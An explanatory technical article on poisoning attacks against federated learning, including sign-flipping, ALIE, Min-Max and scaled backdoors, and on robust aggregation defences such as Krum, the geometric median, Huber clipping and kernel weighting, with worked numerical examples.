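# Kernel-weighted aggregation of client updates as a defence against poisoning in federated learning

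## How federated learning works and why plain averaging is unsafe

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines these changes and applies the result to the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and aimed it at data on mobile phones. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and a risk-prediction service of the Chinese bank WeBank among its deployments.

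The server cannot check the origin of the vectors it receives, and plain averaging does not reduce the weight of vectors that lie far from the rest, so a few clients that send false ones can spoil the model for all the others. One family of defences gives each vector a weight that shrinks with its distance from a central estimate of what clients usually send.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues a round has four steps:

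1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It splits its $s_k$ training examples into small batches, computes for each batch the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It may go through its data several times.
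3. The client returns the result, $w_{t+1}^k$, and keeps the data.
4. The server combines the results into new parameters $w_{t+1}$, and the next round begins.

A *client update* is the vector that a client sends to the server in one round. It may be a gradient, a momentum vector (a running average of recent gradients) or the change in the client's parameters, $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The *aggregation rule* is the function the server uses to combine all the client updates from a round into one.

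The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, in which a client counts in proportion to the number of examples it trained on. If $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\, u_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} s_j}.$$

The two forms agree because the weights $p_k$ sum to one. (Dividing by the examples of the sampled clients follows Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. The pseudocode of McMahan and colleagues sums over all clients and divides by all examples, which gives a proper average only if everyone takes part.)

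FedAvg is popular because it reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues split MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, among 100 clients with 600 images each. The model needed 626 rounds to reach 99% test accuracy when each selected client returned a single gradient, but only 20 rounds when each first took 300 local steps.

Those figures are for *IID data* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every client's dataset comes from the same distribution. With *non-IID data*, the clients' distributions differ. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting the images by digit before distributing them, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. The same two methods then took 483 and 229 rounds. Averaging still worked, but it lost most of its advantage. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022)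 advise assuming non-IID data in practice, because each client usually stores only data it generated itself and a server that cannot see the data cannot confirm that they are IID.

### Honest and Byzantine clients

Nothing in the procedure forces a client to carry out step 2. It can return any vector it likes. McMahan and colleagues were aware of this, and listed "clients that never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical problems that they set aside. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, took the problem up under a name from distributed computing. A *Byzantine client* is one that may send any vector at all, through malice or through a fault, and every other client is *honest*. The definition is generous to the attacker: Blanchard and colleagues let Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see every honest update and work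 together. It also takes in plain accidents, such as the sensor malfunctions and hardware bugs that Pillutla and colleagues mention. (Pillutla and colleagues themselves keep the word "Byzantine" for devices that also break the cryptographic protocol around the aggregation, a narrower use than the common one.)

*Poisoning* means corrupting the shared model through the training process. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. In federated learning, model poisoning amounts to sending a doctored update. It is more powerful than data poisoning because the attacker can send any vector, including those that faithful training could not produce from any dataset. A guarantee against a given number of Byzantine clients therefore also covers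 data poisoning by the same number.

### How one client sets the average

Suppose that $n$ clients take part in a round, that the server weights them equally, and that client $n$ is Byzantine. It wants the aggregate to equal some vector $a$ of its own choosing. Solving for the update it must send gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i + u_n\right) = a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u_n = n\,a - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i = \bar u + n\,(a - \bar u),$$

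where $\bar u$ is the mean of the $n-1$ honest updates. The last form is the easiest to read: start at the honest mean and go $n$ times as far as the average is to move.

Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients, one of which is an attacker. The four honest clients send (0.9, 0.2), (1.1, 0.1), (1.0, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.2), with mean (1.0, 0.2). The attacker wants the model to take the opposite step, (−1.0, −0.2), so it sends (−9.0, −1.8). The five updates then sum to (−5.0, −1.0), and their average is (−1.0, −0.2). Adding honest clients does not prevent this. With 1,000 clients, including one attacker, and the same honest mean, the attacker has to send (−1999, −399.8), which is no harder than sending smaller numbers.

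Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single attacker can control the output of any rule of the form $\sum_i \lambda_i u_i$ with fixed non-zero coefficients $\lambda_i$. To make the rule return a chosen vector $a$, the attacker, client $n$, sends $a/\lambda_n - \sum_{i<n} (\lambda_i/\lambda_n)\,u_i$. The server could stop the attack by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but only if it knew which client to exclude. The server therefore has to choose the weights based on the updates it receives instead of fixing them in advance.

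FedAvg's sample-size weights make the attack easier, because each client reports its own $s_k$. If the four honest clients in the example hold 100 examples each and the attacker claims 9,600, the attacker's weight is 0.96. It can then reverse the step by sending only about (−1.08, −0.22), which is barely longer than an honest update. A false sample size thus gives the attacker control without requiring a conspicuous vector. For this reason, Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning by Minimum γ-Divergence Estimation*, initially weight all clients equally.

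A real attacker does not see the other clients' updates, but it can still bring the aggregate close to its target by guessing their mean. If it uses a guess $\hat u$ in place of the honest mean $\bar u$, the aggregate misses the target by $\frac{n-1}{n}(\bar u - \hat u)$, which is slightly less than the error of the guess. The attacker can get a guess by training honestly on its own data, and with IID data the guess will usually be good.

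The mean of the client updates is the point that minimises the sum of squared distances to them. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) describes it equivalently as the point that maximises a Gaussian likelihood. A Gaussian model assigns a very low probability to a distant update, so the best-fitting centre shifts a long way to make that one update less improbable. The optimum satisfies $\sum_i (u_i - \mu) = 0$, so each update pulls the centre $\mu$ towards itself in proportion to its distance, without limit.

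Experiments by Li, Huang and colleagues support this. They trained a small neural network on MNIST with 20 clients, two of which returned random numbers centred on 5 in place of their updates. Plain averaging reached 96% test accuracy without the attack but failed with it. The server also scaled any aggregate longer than 1 down to length 1, but training still failed, presumably because limiting the length of a step still lets the attacker control its direction. With chest X-ray images and nine clients, a single Byzantine client made training with plain averaging fail completely. Almost any screening would catch attacks this crude, but plain averaging does not screen updates.

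### The breakdown point

The *breakdown point* of an aggregation rule is the smallest fraction of Byzantine clients that can push the aggregate arbitrarily far from the honest updates. For the mean it is $1/n$, because a single client is enough.

Other rules are far more robust. In the example above, the median of the five first coordinates (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and −9.0) is 1.0, whatever the fifth client sends. Pillutla and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the updates, which tolerates corruption of less than half the total weight. No rule that treats clients alike can tolerate corruption of half the clients, because the Byzantine half can reproduce the pattern of the honest updates somewhere else, leaving the server with two equal groups and no basis for choosing between them.

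A high breakdown point is a weaker assurance than it sounds. If the Byzantine share is $\theta < 1/2$, the classical bound that Pillutla and colleagues cite places the geometric median no further from the honest mean than

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times the distance of the farthest honest update. The factor is about 2.7 at a share of 20%, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%. It is a worst case and typical errors may be much smaller, but a rule can do a good deal of harm to a model before it formally breaks down.

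### Why the server cannot inspect the data

In ordinary machine learning, an operator who suspects poisoning can search the training set for altered examples. In federated learning, the operator has no access to the training data and so, as Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues point out, cannot inspect them for tampering. This secrecy is usually the reason for choosing federated learning. In June 2025 the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) recommended the technique for cases where sensitivity or regulation makes it impractical to centralise the data.

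Blanchard and colleagues note that a server that receives only an update vector cannot tell whether it came from real data. To check by repeating the calculation, the server would need the client's data, and sending that would defeat the purpose of distributing the work and, in most federated settings, break the promise of privacy. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the average of the updates. When the server does see the separate updates, its main evidence is their positions relative to one another.

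### Weighting by distance

The defence uses that evidence to weight the updates. The server first estimates a centre, a vector that represents the typical honest update, using a method that a few extreme values cannot move far, such as the median of each coordinate. It then averages the updates, giving less weight to those farther from the centre. The weights commonly follow a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped curve whose width is called its bandwidth. In the five-client example, the coordinate-wise median is (1.0, 0.2). The honest updates lie within 0.15 of it and the attacker's lies 10.2 away, so any curve that drops to nearly zero between those distances gives an aggregate close to the honest mean. In the MNIST experiment of Li, Huang and colleagues, a rule of this kind, called the γ-mean, kept 96% accuracy under the attack that defeated the plain average.

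In practice, honest and malicious updates seldom separate so cleanly, partly because honest clients also differ from one another. A phone whose owner writes in a minority language, or a hospital with unusual patients, will send an update far from the centre, and a weight that depends only on distance will discount it just as it discounts an attack. This wastes data, and the model may end up performing worst for the clients whose data it most needed.

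The other difficulty is that attackers can keep their updates close to the honest ones. Li, Guo and colleagues observe that early, crude attacks produced vectors that a defence could find and discard because they were far from the honest ones, and that later attacks use statistics of genuine updates to stay close. NIST says that motivated adversaries can get past the existing robust aggregation rules by adding constraints to the problem they solve when they construct an attack. Staying close slows the attack. In the five-client example, an attacker that keeps within 0.14 of the honest mean shifts a plain average by at most 0.028 in one round. But training can run for hundreds of rounds, and small shifts in a constant direction may add up.

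The more the updates from honest clients differ, the easier it is for an attacker to hide a poisoned update among them. A kernel bandwidth wide enough to keep the update from a hospital with unusual patients will also keep an attacker's update at the same distance.

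## Deciding which attacks to defend against

No aggregation rule does best against every attack, so choosing a rule starts with a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker controls, what it can see and what it wants.

### The threat model

Published papers use very different estimates of the share of clients that are Byzantine. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier studies and gives the attacker 20% of the clients in each round. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) cites a study of production systems that put the share below 0.1%. Both can be reasonable, depending on the number of clients. An attacker must compromise 5,000 phones to control 0.1% of five million, while one compromised hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the clients.

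Some rules need the number of Byzantine clients, $f$ out of $n$, as an input, such as the truncated-quadratic rule, which ignores every update beyond a cut-off distance. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, suggest setting $f$ to the largest value the rule can tolerate, $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$, when the true number is unknown. In their analysis, overestimating $f$ makes the aggregate less accurate, while underestimating it lets outliers through and can make training diverge.

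The next assumption is whether the Byzantine clients collude. Colluders can pool their data to estimate what honest clients send, and they can all send the same vector so that it looks like a point of agreement. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, whose attack appears below, also suggest dividing the work, with one client sending a huge vector in case the server uses plain averaging and the others sending vectors designed to evade a robust rule.

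Gong and colleagues assume an attacker that sees no honest updates and has only the clean datasets of the clients it controls. Many defences are designed for an omniscient attacker, which is safer because an attacker can guess the honest mean well when data are IID. It is also safer to assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, because an attacker that knows the bandwidth of a kernel rule can place its updates at the distance where they most influence the aggregate.

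The last assumption is about the attacker's goal. An *untargeted* attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A *targeted* attack causes errors on a chosen class or subset of the data and leaves the rest alone. A *backdoor* is a targeted attack that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger, such as a bright square in the corner of an image. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, consider untargeted attacks less interesting, because the attacker gains nothing lasting and the server will notice. A server that monitors only test accuracy may never detect a backdoor.

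### Attacks that need no view of other clients

To compare attacks by distance, let $\bar u$ be the mean of the $n-f$ honest updates and let $r$ be their root-mean-square distance from it:

$$r^2 = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert u_i - \bar u\rVert^2 .$$

In a *loud attack*, the attacker sends updates whose distance from $\bar u$ is many times $r$. In a *stealthy attack*, the updates are no farther from $\bar u$ than those of some honest clients.

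In a **Gaussian noise** attack, the client sends a random vector $v \sim N(0, s^2 I)$. In $d$ dimensions, its length is about $s\sqrt d$. The network that Baruch and colleagues trained on MNIST has almost 80,000 parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 per parameter gives a vector about 280 long. An attacker can hide the noise by making $s$ small, but small, independent noise with mean zero largely cancels in the average and does little harm.

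In a **sign-flipping** attack, the client computes its honest update $u$ and sends $v = -c\,u$, usually with $c = 1$. Literal **bit-flipping** inverts bits in the stored numbers, as a hardware fault might. Flipping an exponent bit can make a number enormous, while flipping the sign bit only reverses its sign. In experiments, the name often refers to a plain sign flip. With $c = 1$, a sign-flipped update lies about $\sqrt{4\lVert\bar u\rVert^2 + r^2}$ from the honest mean $\bar u$ if the client's deviation from $\bar u$, of length $r$, is unrelated to the direction of $\bar u$.

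In a **label-flipping** attack, the client changes the labels of its training examples and otherwise follows the protocol. In digit classification, the usual static version replaces label $b$ with $9-b$. A dynamic version picks the label to which the current shared model assigns the lowest probability. Because the client's update comes from real training on real inputs, it can only be so far from the mean of the honest updates.

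**Backdoors with scaled updates.** The client trains on a mixture of clean examples and examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, then scales the resulting update $b$ and sends $v = \lambda b$. With equal weights, $\lambda = n$ cancels the server's division by $n$. If the honest updates are small, as they tend to be late in training, a single round then roughly replaces the shared model with the attacker's. However, $v$ is about $n$ times as long as an ordinary update, which makes it easy to detect. With a smaller $\lambda$, the attack is harder to detect but takes more rounds.

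### Attacks built from honest statistics

**Inner product manipulation (IPM).** All Byzantine clients send a negative multiple of the honest mean, $v = -c\,\bar u$, at a distance of $(1+c)\lVert\bar u\rVert$ from it. The aim is an aggregate with a negative inner product with $\bar u$, so that the model steps in the wrong direction. Under plain averaging the aggregate is

$$\frac{(n-f) - cf}{n}\,\bar u,$$

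which changes direction once $c$ exceeds $(n-f)/f$.

**A Little Is Enough (ALIE).** Baruch and colleagues designed this attack around rules that take a median or trimmed mean of each coordinate. The colluders use their own data to estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of every coordinate $j$, and all of them send

$$v_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j .$$

The attacker wants the largest shift $z$ that keeps the median at a Byzantine value. This requires $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1\rfloor - f$ honest clients to lie farther out than the Byzantine values, so the attacker takes the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z) < (n-s)/n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 24 Byzantine clients out of 50, $s$ is 2, $(n-s)/n$ is 0.96 and $z$ is 1.75. A stricter calculation uses $(n-f-s)/(n-f) = 24/26$, because the $s$ clients must be honest, and gives 1.43. With 6 Byzantine clients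 out of 20, the original formula gives only 0.67.

Summing the squared shifts over all coordinates shows that the ALIE vector lies exactly $zr$ from the honest mean, if the estimates are right, so its weight under a distance-based rule depends on $z$. At $z = 0.67$ the vector is closer to the honest mean than a typical honest update. At $z = 1.75$ no single coordinate looks odd, but the whole vector may stand out, because in high dimensions the distances of honest updates often cluster around $r$. Baruch and colleagues used $z = 1.5$ on MNIST with 12 Byzantine clients out of 51, although their formula, applied to all 51 clients, gives about 0.6. Their attack was therefore easier to detect by distance than one using the formula's value.

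A small shift does damage because it is in the same direction for every parameter in every round. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's update by half a standard deviation, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small colour photographs, fell from 59.6% to 28.4%.

The attack also has a backdoor version, in which the attacker trains with a loss that rewards the backdoor and penalises distance from the honest mean, then clamps every coordinate to the range $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$. The tests used $z = 0.2$, so the poisoned vector lay within about $0.2r$ of the mean, and a distance-based rule would give it nearly full weight.

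**Min-Max and Min-Sum.** Here the attacker chooses a harmful direction $p$, for instance $-\bar u/\lVert\bar u\rVert$, and sends $v = \bar u + \gamma p$ with the largest $\gamma$ that passes a test of distance. For Min-Max, $v$ may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert v - u_i\rVert \le \max_{i,j}\lVert u_i - u_j\rVert .$$

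Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances in the same way:

$$\sum_i \lVert v - u_i\rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2 .$$

All indices run over honest clients. Expanding the Min-Sum condition around $\bar u$ gives $\lVert v - \bar u\rVert \le \max_i \lVert u_i - \bar u\rVert$, so the attacker's update is exactly as far from $\bar u$ as the farthest honest update. A Min-Max update can be somewhat farther away, but always less than twice that distance.

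**Mimic.** Every Byzantine client copies the update of one honest client, $v = u_{i^*}$, usually one whose update lies far out along the direction in which honest updates vary most. No distance test can separate the copies from the original. The attack does harm by over-representing the chosen client. With 6 Byzantine clients out of 20, that client's update gets 7/20 of the weight in a plain average, instead of the 1/14 it would get among the honest clients alone. This hardly matters if the data are IID, but otherwise the model drifts towards one client's data and the other honest clients lose influence.

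### The same attack can be loud or stealthy

The name of an attack does not settle how far away its updates lie. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier experiments ran IPM with $c = 0.1$, which produces no outlier and which a plain average can handle. For their own tests they chose $c = 3(n-f)/f$ to make the attack vectors longer than honest gradients. (They print the factor with a second minus sign, which would make the vector point the honest way, so this is probably a slip.)

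With 6 Byzantine clients out of 20, their factor is 7. The plain average becomes $-1.4\,\bar u$, which is a longer step than the honest one and in the wrong direction. With $c = 0.1$ the average is $0.67\,\bar u$, a shorter step in the right direction. The attack vectors lie $8\lVert\bar u\rVert$ from the honest mean in the first case and $1.1\lVert\bar u\rVert$ in the second.

Whether $1.1\lVert\bar u\rVert$ is inside the honest spread depends on how much honest clients disagree. If $r$ is twice $\lVert\bar u\rVert$, the weak version lies at $0.55r$, well inside, and the strong one at $4r$. In the earlier example, the four honest clients had a mean of (1.0, 0.2), and the farthest honest update was 0.14 from it. IPM with $c = 0.1$ sends (−0.1, −0.02), which is 1.12 from the mean, so even the weak version is far outside the honest spread.

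Sign-flipping behaves the same way. Its updates are about $10r$ from $\bar u$ when $\lVert\bar u\rVert$ is five times $r$, but only $1.4r$ away when $\lVert\bar u\rVert$ is half of $r$. Since $\bar u$ shrinks as the model approaches its optimum while the differences between clients remain, an attack that is easy to detect early in a training run can become stealthy later in the same run. A claim that a rule resists IPM or sign-flipping is therefore hard to interpret without the attack's scaling factor and the spread of the honest updates.

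### When plain averaging is the better defence

A robust aggregation rule can do more harm than the attack itself if the attack is weak enough. Peng, Li and Ling prove a version of this for label poisoning, assuming that poisoned clients may change any share of their labels but must otherwise follow the protocol, and that every client holds the same number of examples.

The proof compares two distances. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean, and let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest mean. If poisoned clients make up a share $\theta$ of the total, the plain average misses the honest mean by $\theta$ times the average deviation of the poisoned clients, which is at most $\theta A$. A robust rule has a guarantee of a different form: its error is at most $\rho\,\xi$, for some constant $\rho$ that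 depends on the rule. No rule can achieve

$$\rho < \min\left\{\frac{\theta}{1-2\theta},\, 1\right\},$$

because the server might receive the same set of vectors with different clients as the honest ones, and it has to give the same answer in both cases.

The error that remains after long training, measured as the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss, is of order $\theta^2A^2$ for the mean and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for the robust rule. Since $\theta/(1-2\theta)$ is larger than $\theta$, the mean has the better guarantee whenever $A$ is no larger than $\xi$. When $A$ and $\xi$ are equal, the robust rule's error bound is at least 1.6 times the mean's at a poisoned share of 10%, and at least 6 times at 30%.

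With IID data, $\xi$ is small and the argument fails. But if each client holds a single class, honest gradients point in very different directions, and a client with wrong labels is hardly more unusual than the rest. For softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, Peng, Li and Ling prove that $A$ is then at most of the same order as $\xi$. They tested this with ten clients, one poisoned. The mean outperformed the other rules when each client held one class, but other rules did as well or better on milder splits.

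In an extended version with the same main title, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) cover clients that send momentum vectors computed from random samples. They also prove that no algorithm that does not use the clients' identities can achieve an error of lower order than $\theta^2\min\{A^2, \xi^2\}$. The mean achieves this order when $A$ is at most of order $\xi$.

The paper's detailed results suggest that the mean is the better choice in fewer practical cases than the title implies. On MNIST, when most clients had data from very few classes, the mean was the most accurate rule at every rate of label-flipping. On a less extreme but still strongly non-IID split, with all of the poisoned client's labels flipped, the mean reached 83.3% accuracy, against 94.5% for LFighter, a defence that clusters the gradients and discards the suspicious cluster. On the most uneven split, the mean was the most accurate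 even when no labels were flipped, reaching 94.6% against 80.1% for the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each coordinate. Much of the mean's advantage therefore comes from keeping honest clients that robust rules discard. The experiments include no kernel-weighted rule, but a narrow kernel would give less weight to the same clients.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks with no server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. When clients' data differ enough, the weighted mean can do better if some honest client has a higher share of poisoned neighbours than the network as a whole, if the honest clients do not form a connected network, or if their network is sparse and the share of poisoned neighbours is high.

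The guarantee depends on the limit $A$. An attacker who can only mislabel emails as "not spam" stays within that limit, but one who can modify the client software can exceed it and control the mean with a single client. The guarantee also fails if the server weights clients by the sample sizes they report. Plain averaging is therefore a reasonable defence only if the server weights clients equally and the operator has good reason to believe that they run the genuine software.

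### The attacks compared

In the table, "own data" means that a client can mount the attack alone. If an attack requires honest clients' statistics, colluders can estimate them from their own data, with some loss of accuracy.

| Attack | Distance from the honest mean | Collusion | Knowledge required | Loud or stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | About $s\sqrt d$ | None | None | Loud at any harmful strength |
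| Sign-flipping ($c=1$) | About $\sqrt{4\lVert\bar u\rVert^2+r^2}$ | None | Own data | Either |
| Label-flipping | At most $A$ | None | Own data; the dynamic version also uses the shared model | Stealthy if data are strongly non-IID |
| Scaled backdoor | About $\lambda\lVert b\rVert$ | None | Own data, and $n$ for full replacement | Loud at $\lambda = n$ |
| IPM, $c = 0.1$ | $1.1\lVert\bar u\rVert$ | Shared vector | Honest mean | Stealthy if honest clients disagree widely |
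| IPM, $c = 3(n-f)/f$ | $(1+c)\lVert\bar u\rVert$ | Shared vector | Honest mean, $n$ and $f$ | Usually loud |
| ALIE | $zr$ | Pooled data, shared vector | Mean and spread of each coordinate, $n$ and $f$ | Stealthy, less so at large $z$ |
| ALIE backdoor | At most $zr$ | Pooled data, shared vector | As for ALIE | Stealthy |
| Min-Sum | That of the farthest honest update | Shared vector | All honest updates | Stealthy |
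| Min-Max | Less than twice that of the farthest honest update | Shared vector | All honest updates | Stealthy |
| Mimic | That of the copied client | Shared target | Honest updates, to choose and copy one | Stealthy |

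## Choosing an aggregation rule: kernel weights and the alternatives

A server can limit the effect of any single update without knowing which updates are false. Aggregation rules differ mainly in how much influence a distant update keeps and in what the operator must know in advance: the number of Byzantine clients $f$, a distance scale, or some trusted data. A convenient test for the simpler rules is the five-client example, in which one attacker moved the average from the honest mean of (1.0, 0.2) to (−1.0, −0.2).

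### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter across clients and needs no tuning. However, a median is noisier than a mean. For normally distributed values and many clients, its variance is about 1.6 times as large. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, state that its error is of a suboptimal order when each client has fewer training examples than there are clients, a situation they consider quite likely in practice.

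The *trimmed mean* drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the remaining $n-2f$, so the operator has to supply $f$. With $f=1$, the example gives (0.97, 0.17). This is slightly too low because the rule drops an honest high value along with the attacker's low one. According to Zhao and colleagues, the trimmed mean handles a small share of Byzantine clients as well as any rule can, but becomes inefficient as that share approaches one half.

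Both rules look at one parameter at a time, which is the weakness that ALIE exploits.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole vectors and returns one of them unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluders can defeat the more obvious rule of choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One sends a vector so remote that it moves the mean of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that mean, which always has the smallest sum.

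Krum therefore ignores each update's most distant neighbours. The score of update $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$, and the server returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, with $f=1$, each score adds up two distances. The honest updates score between 0.02 and 0.07 and the attacker scores over 200. Krum returns (1.0, 0.2), which happens to equal the honest mean.

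Krum needs $f$ as an input, and Blanchard and colleagues prove its resilience only for $2f+2<n$. The proof also requires honest updates to agree closely. For 20 clients with 6 Byzantine ones, the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient must be less than about one fourteenth of the gradient's length. Larger training batches help, but the condition fails near the optimum, where the gradient shrinks. Krum's computation also grows with the square of the number of clients, since the server compares every pair of updates. For 1,000 clients, that means computing about half a million distances between vectors that may have millions of entries.

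Returning a single update wastes the work of all the other clients. Multi-Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues call $m$-Krum, picks an update, removes it from the list, repeats until it has $m$ updates, and returns their average. Scoring the updates once and taking the $m$ with the lowest scores would take less computation, but Blanchard and colleagues did not prove that this shortcut is resilient.

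Both versions are vulnerable to stealthy attacks. The average squared distance from a vector to the honest updates is $a^2+r^2$, where $a$ is the vector's distance from the honest mean and $r$ is the root-mean-square distance of the honest updates from it. For a typical honest update $a$ is about $r$, so a Byzantine vector within $r$ of the honest mean tends to score better than honest updates. Colluders who all send the same vector improve their scores further, because they are at distance zero from one another. *FedRDF* (Mármol Campos, Gonzalez-Vidal and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason Krum failed against the Min-Max attack in its tests.

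### Rules that weight updates by distance

The remaining distance-based rules keep every update in the calculation and vary its weight. All of them look for a centre $c$ at which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(d_i)\,(u_i - c) = 0, \qquad d_i = \lVert u_i - c\rVert .$$

The function $w$ gives the weight of an update at distance $d$ from the centre $c$, and $d\,w(d)$ is the update's *pull*, or how strongly it draws the centre towards itself. The aggregate is the value of $c$ at which the pulls cancel. Because the weights and $c$ depend on each other, the server usually starts from a guess for $c$ and alternates between computing the weights and moving the centre.

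The *geometric median* gives each update the weight $1/d$, so an update's pull is 1 at any distance and an attacker gains nothing by moving farther away. Pillutla and colleagues chose it for their rule, Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA), partly because it needs no estimate of the number of corrupted clients. Its weakness is that it can be inaccurate even when there is no attack. If honest updates are spread unevenly around their mean, the geometric median differs from that mean, however many clients take part.

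*Centred clipping*, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2021, limits the pull only beyond a radius $\tau$. As Wang and colleagues write it, the server starts from a reference vector $v$ and computes

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

The server leaves updates within distance $\tau$ of the reference $v$ unchanged. For any other update, it shortens the difference from $v$ to length $\tau$ and keeps its direction. The reference can be the previous round's aggregate, but if the server takes only one step, the new aggregate can then be at most $\tau$ away from the previous one.

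*Huber loss minimisation* also compromises between the mean and the geometric median. The server seeks the centre that minimises the total Huber loss over the updates. For an update at distance $d$ from the centre, this loss is $d^2/2$ up to a threshold $\tau$ and grows linearly beyond it. Zhao and colleagues find the centre by repeatedly averaging the updates with weights $\min(1, \tau/d)$. Their step divides by the total weight, whereas centred clipping divides by the number of updates $n$, but both have the same fixed points, where the clipped differences between the updates and the centre sum to zero. Wang and colleagues prove the two methods equivalent. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean and a very small one the geometric median.

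The two papers differ on whether this rule requires $f$, and each is right about its own threshold. Zhao and colleagues derive theirs without $f$, from the number of parameters, the number of examples per client and the gradient noise. Wang and colleagues include the Byzantine share in their formula for $\tau$. However, the version without $f$ assumes that clients' data are IID or differ only moderately, and the operator still has to know the scale of the gradient noise.

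When clients hold different amounts of data, Zhao and colleagues give client $i$, with $s_i$ examples, its own threshold $\tau_i = T_0 + M/\sqrt{s_i}$, where $T_0$ and $M$ are constants. An honest client with many examples should send a gradient close to the true one, so a large distance is more suspicious from such a client than from one with few examples. But the loss also multiplies each client's term by $s_i$, so the cap on a client's influence is $s_iT_0 + M\sqrt{s_i}$, which rises with the sample size the client claims. Their analysis assumes that Byzantine clients make up a small share of the clients and hold a small share of the examples. The assumption about examples may not hold if the server accepts false sample sizes.

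The *truncated-quadratic* (TQ) rule, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, has the loss $d^2/2$ up to $\tau$ and a constant loss beyond it. An update therefore has weight 1 inside the cut-off and 0 outside. To set the cut-off, the server takes the coordinate-wise median $m$ as a rough centre and estimates the spread from the median absolute deviation (MAD) of each coordinate, the median distance of the values from their own median. If $\hat V$ is the sum of the squared MADs and $\delta = f/n$ is the assumed Byzantine share, then

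$$\tau^2 = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(\lVert v - m\rVert^2 + \hat V\right).$$

In the example, both MADs are 0.1, so $\hat V = 0.02$. With $f=1$ and the median as the starting point, $\tau$ is 0.28. This cut-off includes all four honest updates and excludes the attacker's, so the rule returns exactly the honest mean.

The cut-off depends heavily on the assumed $f$. If $v$ has reached the centre and $\hat V$ estimates $r^2$ correctly, the cut-off is $3r$ at an assumed share of 10%, about $1.5r$ at 30% and $1.1r$ at 45%. The last figure is close to the distance of a typical honest update, so an operator who sets $f$ to its maximum for safety may exclude many honest clients.

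The *Gaussian kernel* replaces this sharp cutoff with the smooth weight $\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. The γ-mean and maximum correntropy aggregation (MCA) are rules of this kind. The last column of the table gives the result for the five-client example with $\tau = h = 0.3$.

| Rule | Weight at distance $d$ | Pull at distance $d$ | To be set in advance | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
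| Mean | 1 | $d$, without limit | Nothing | (−1.00, −0.20) |
| Geometric median | $1/d$ | Constant | Nothing | (0.98, 0.20) |
| Huber, centred clipping | $\min(1, \tau/d)$ | $d$ up to $\tau$, then stays at $\tau$ | $\tau$ | (0.93, 0.19) |
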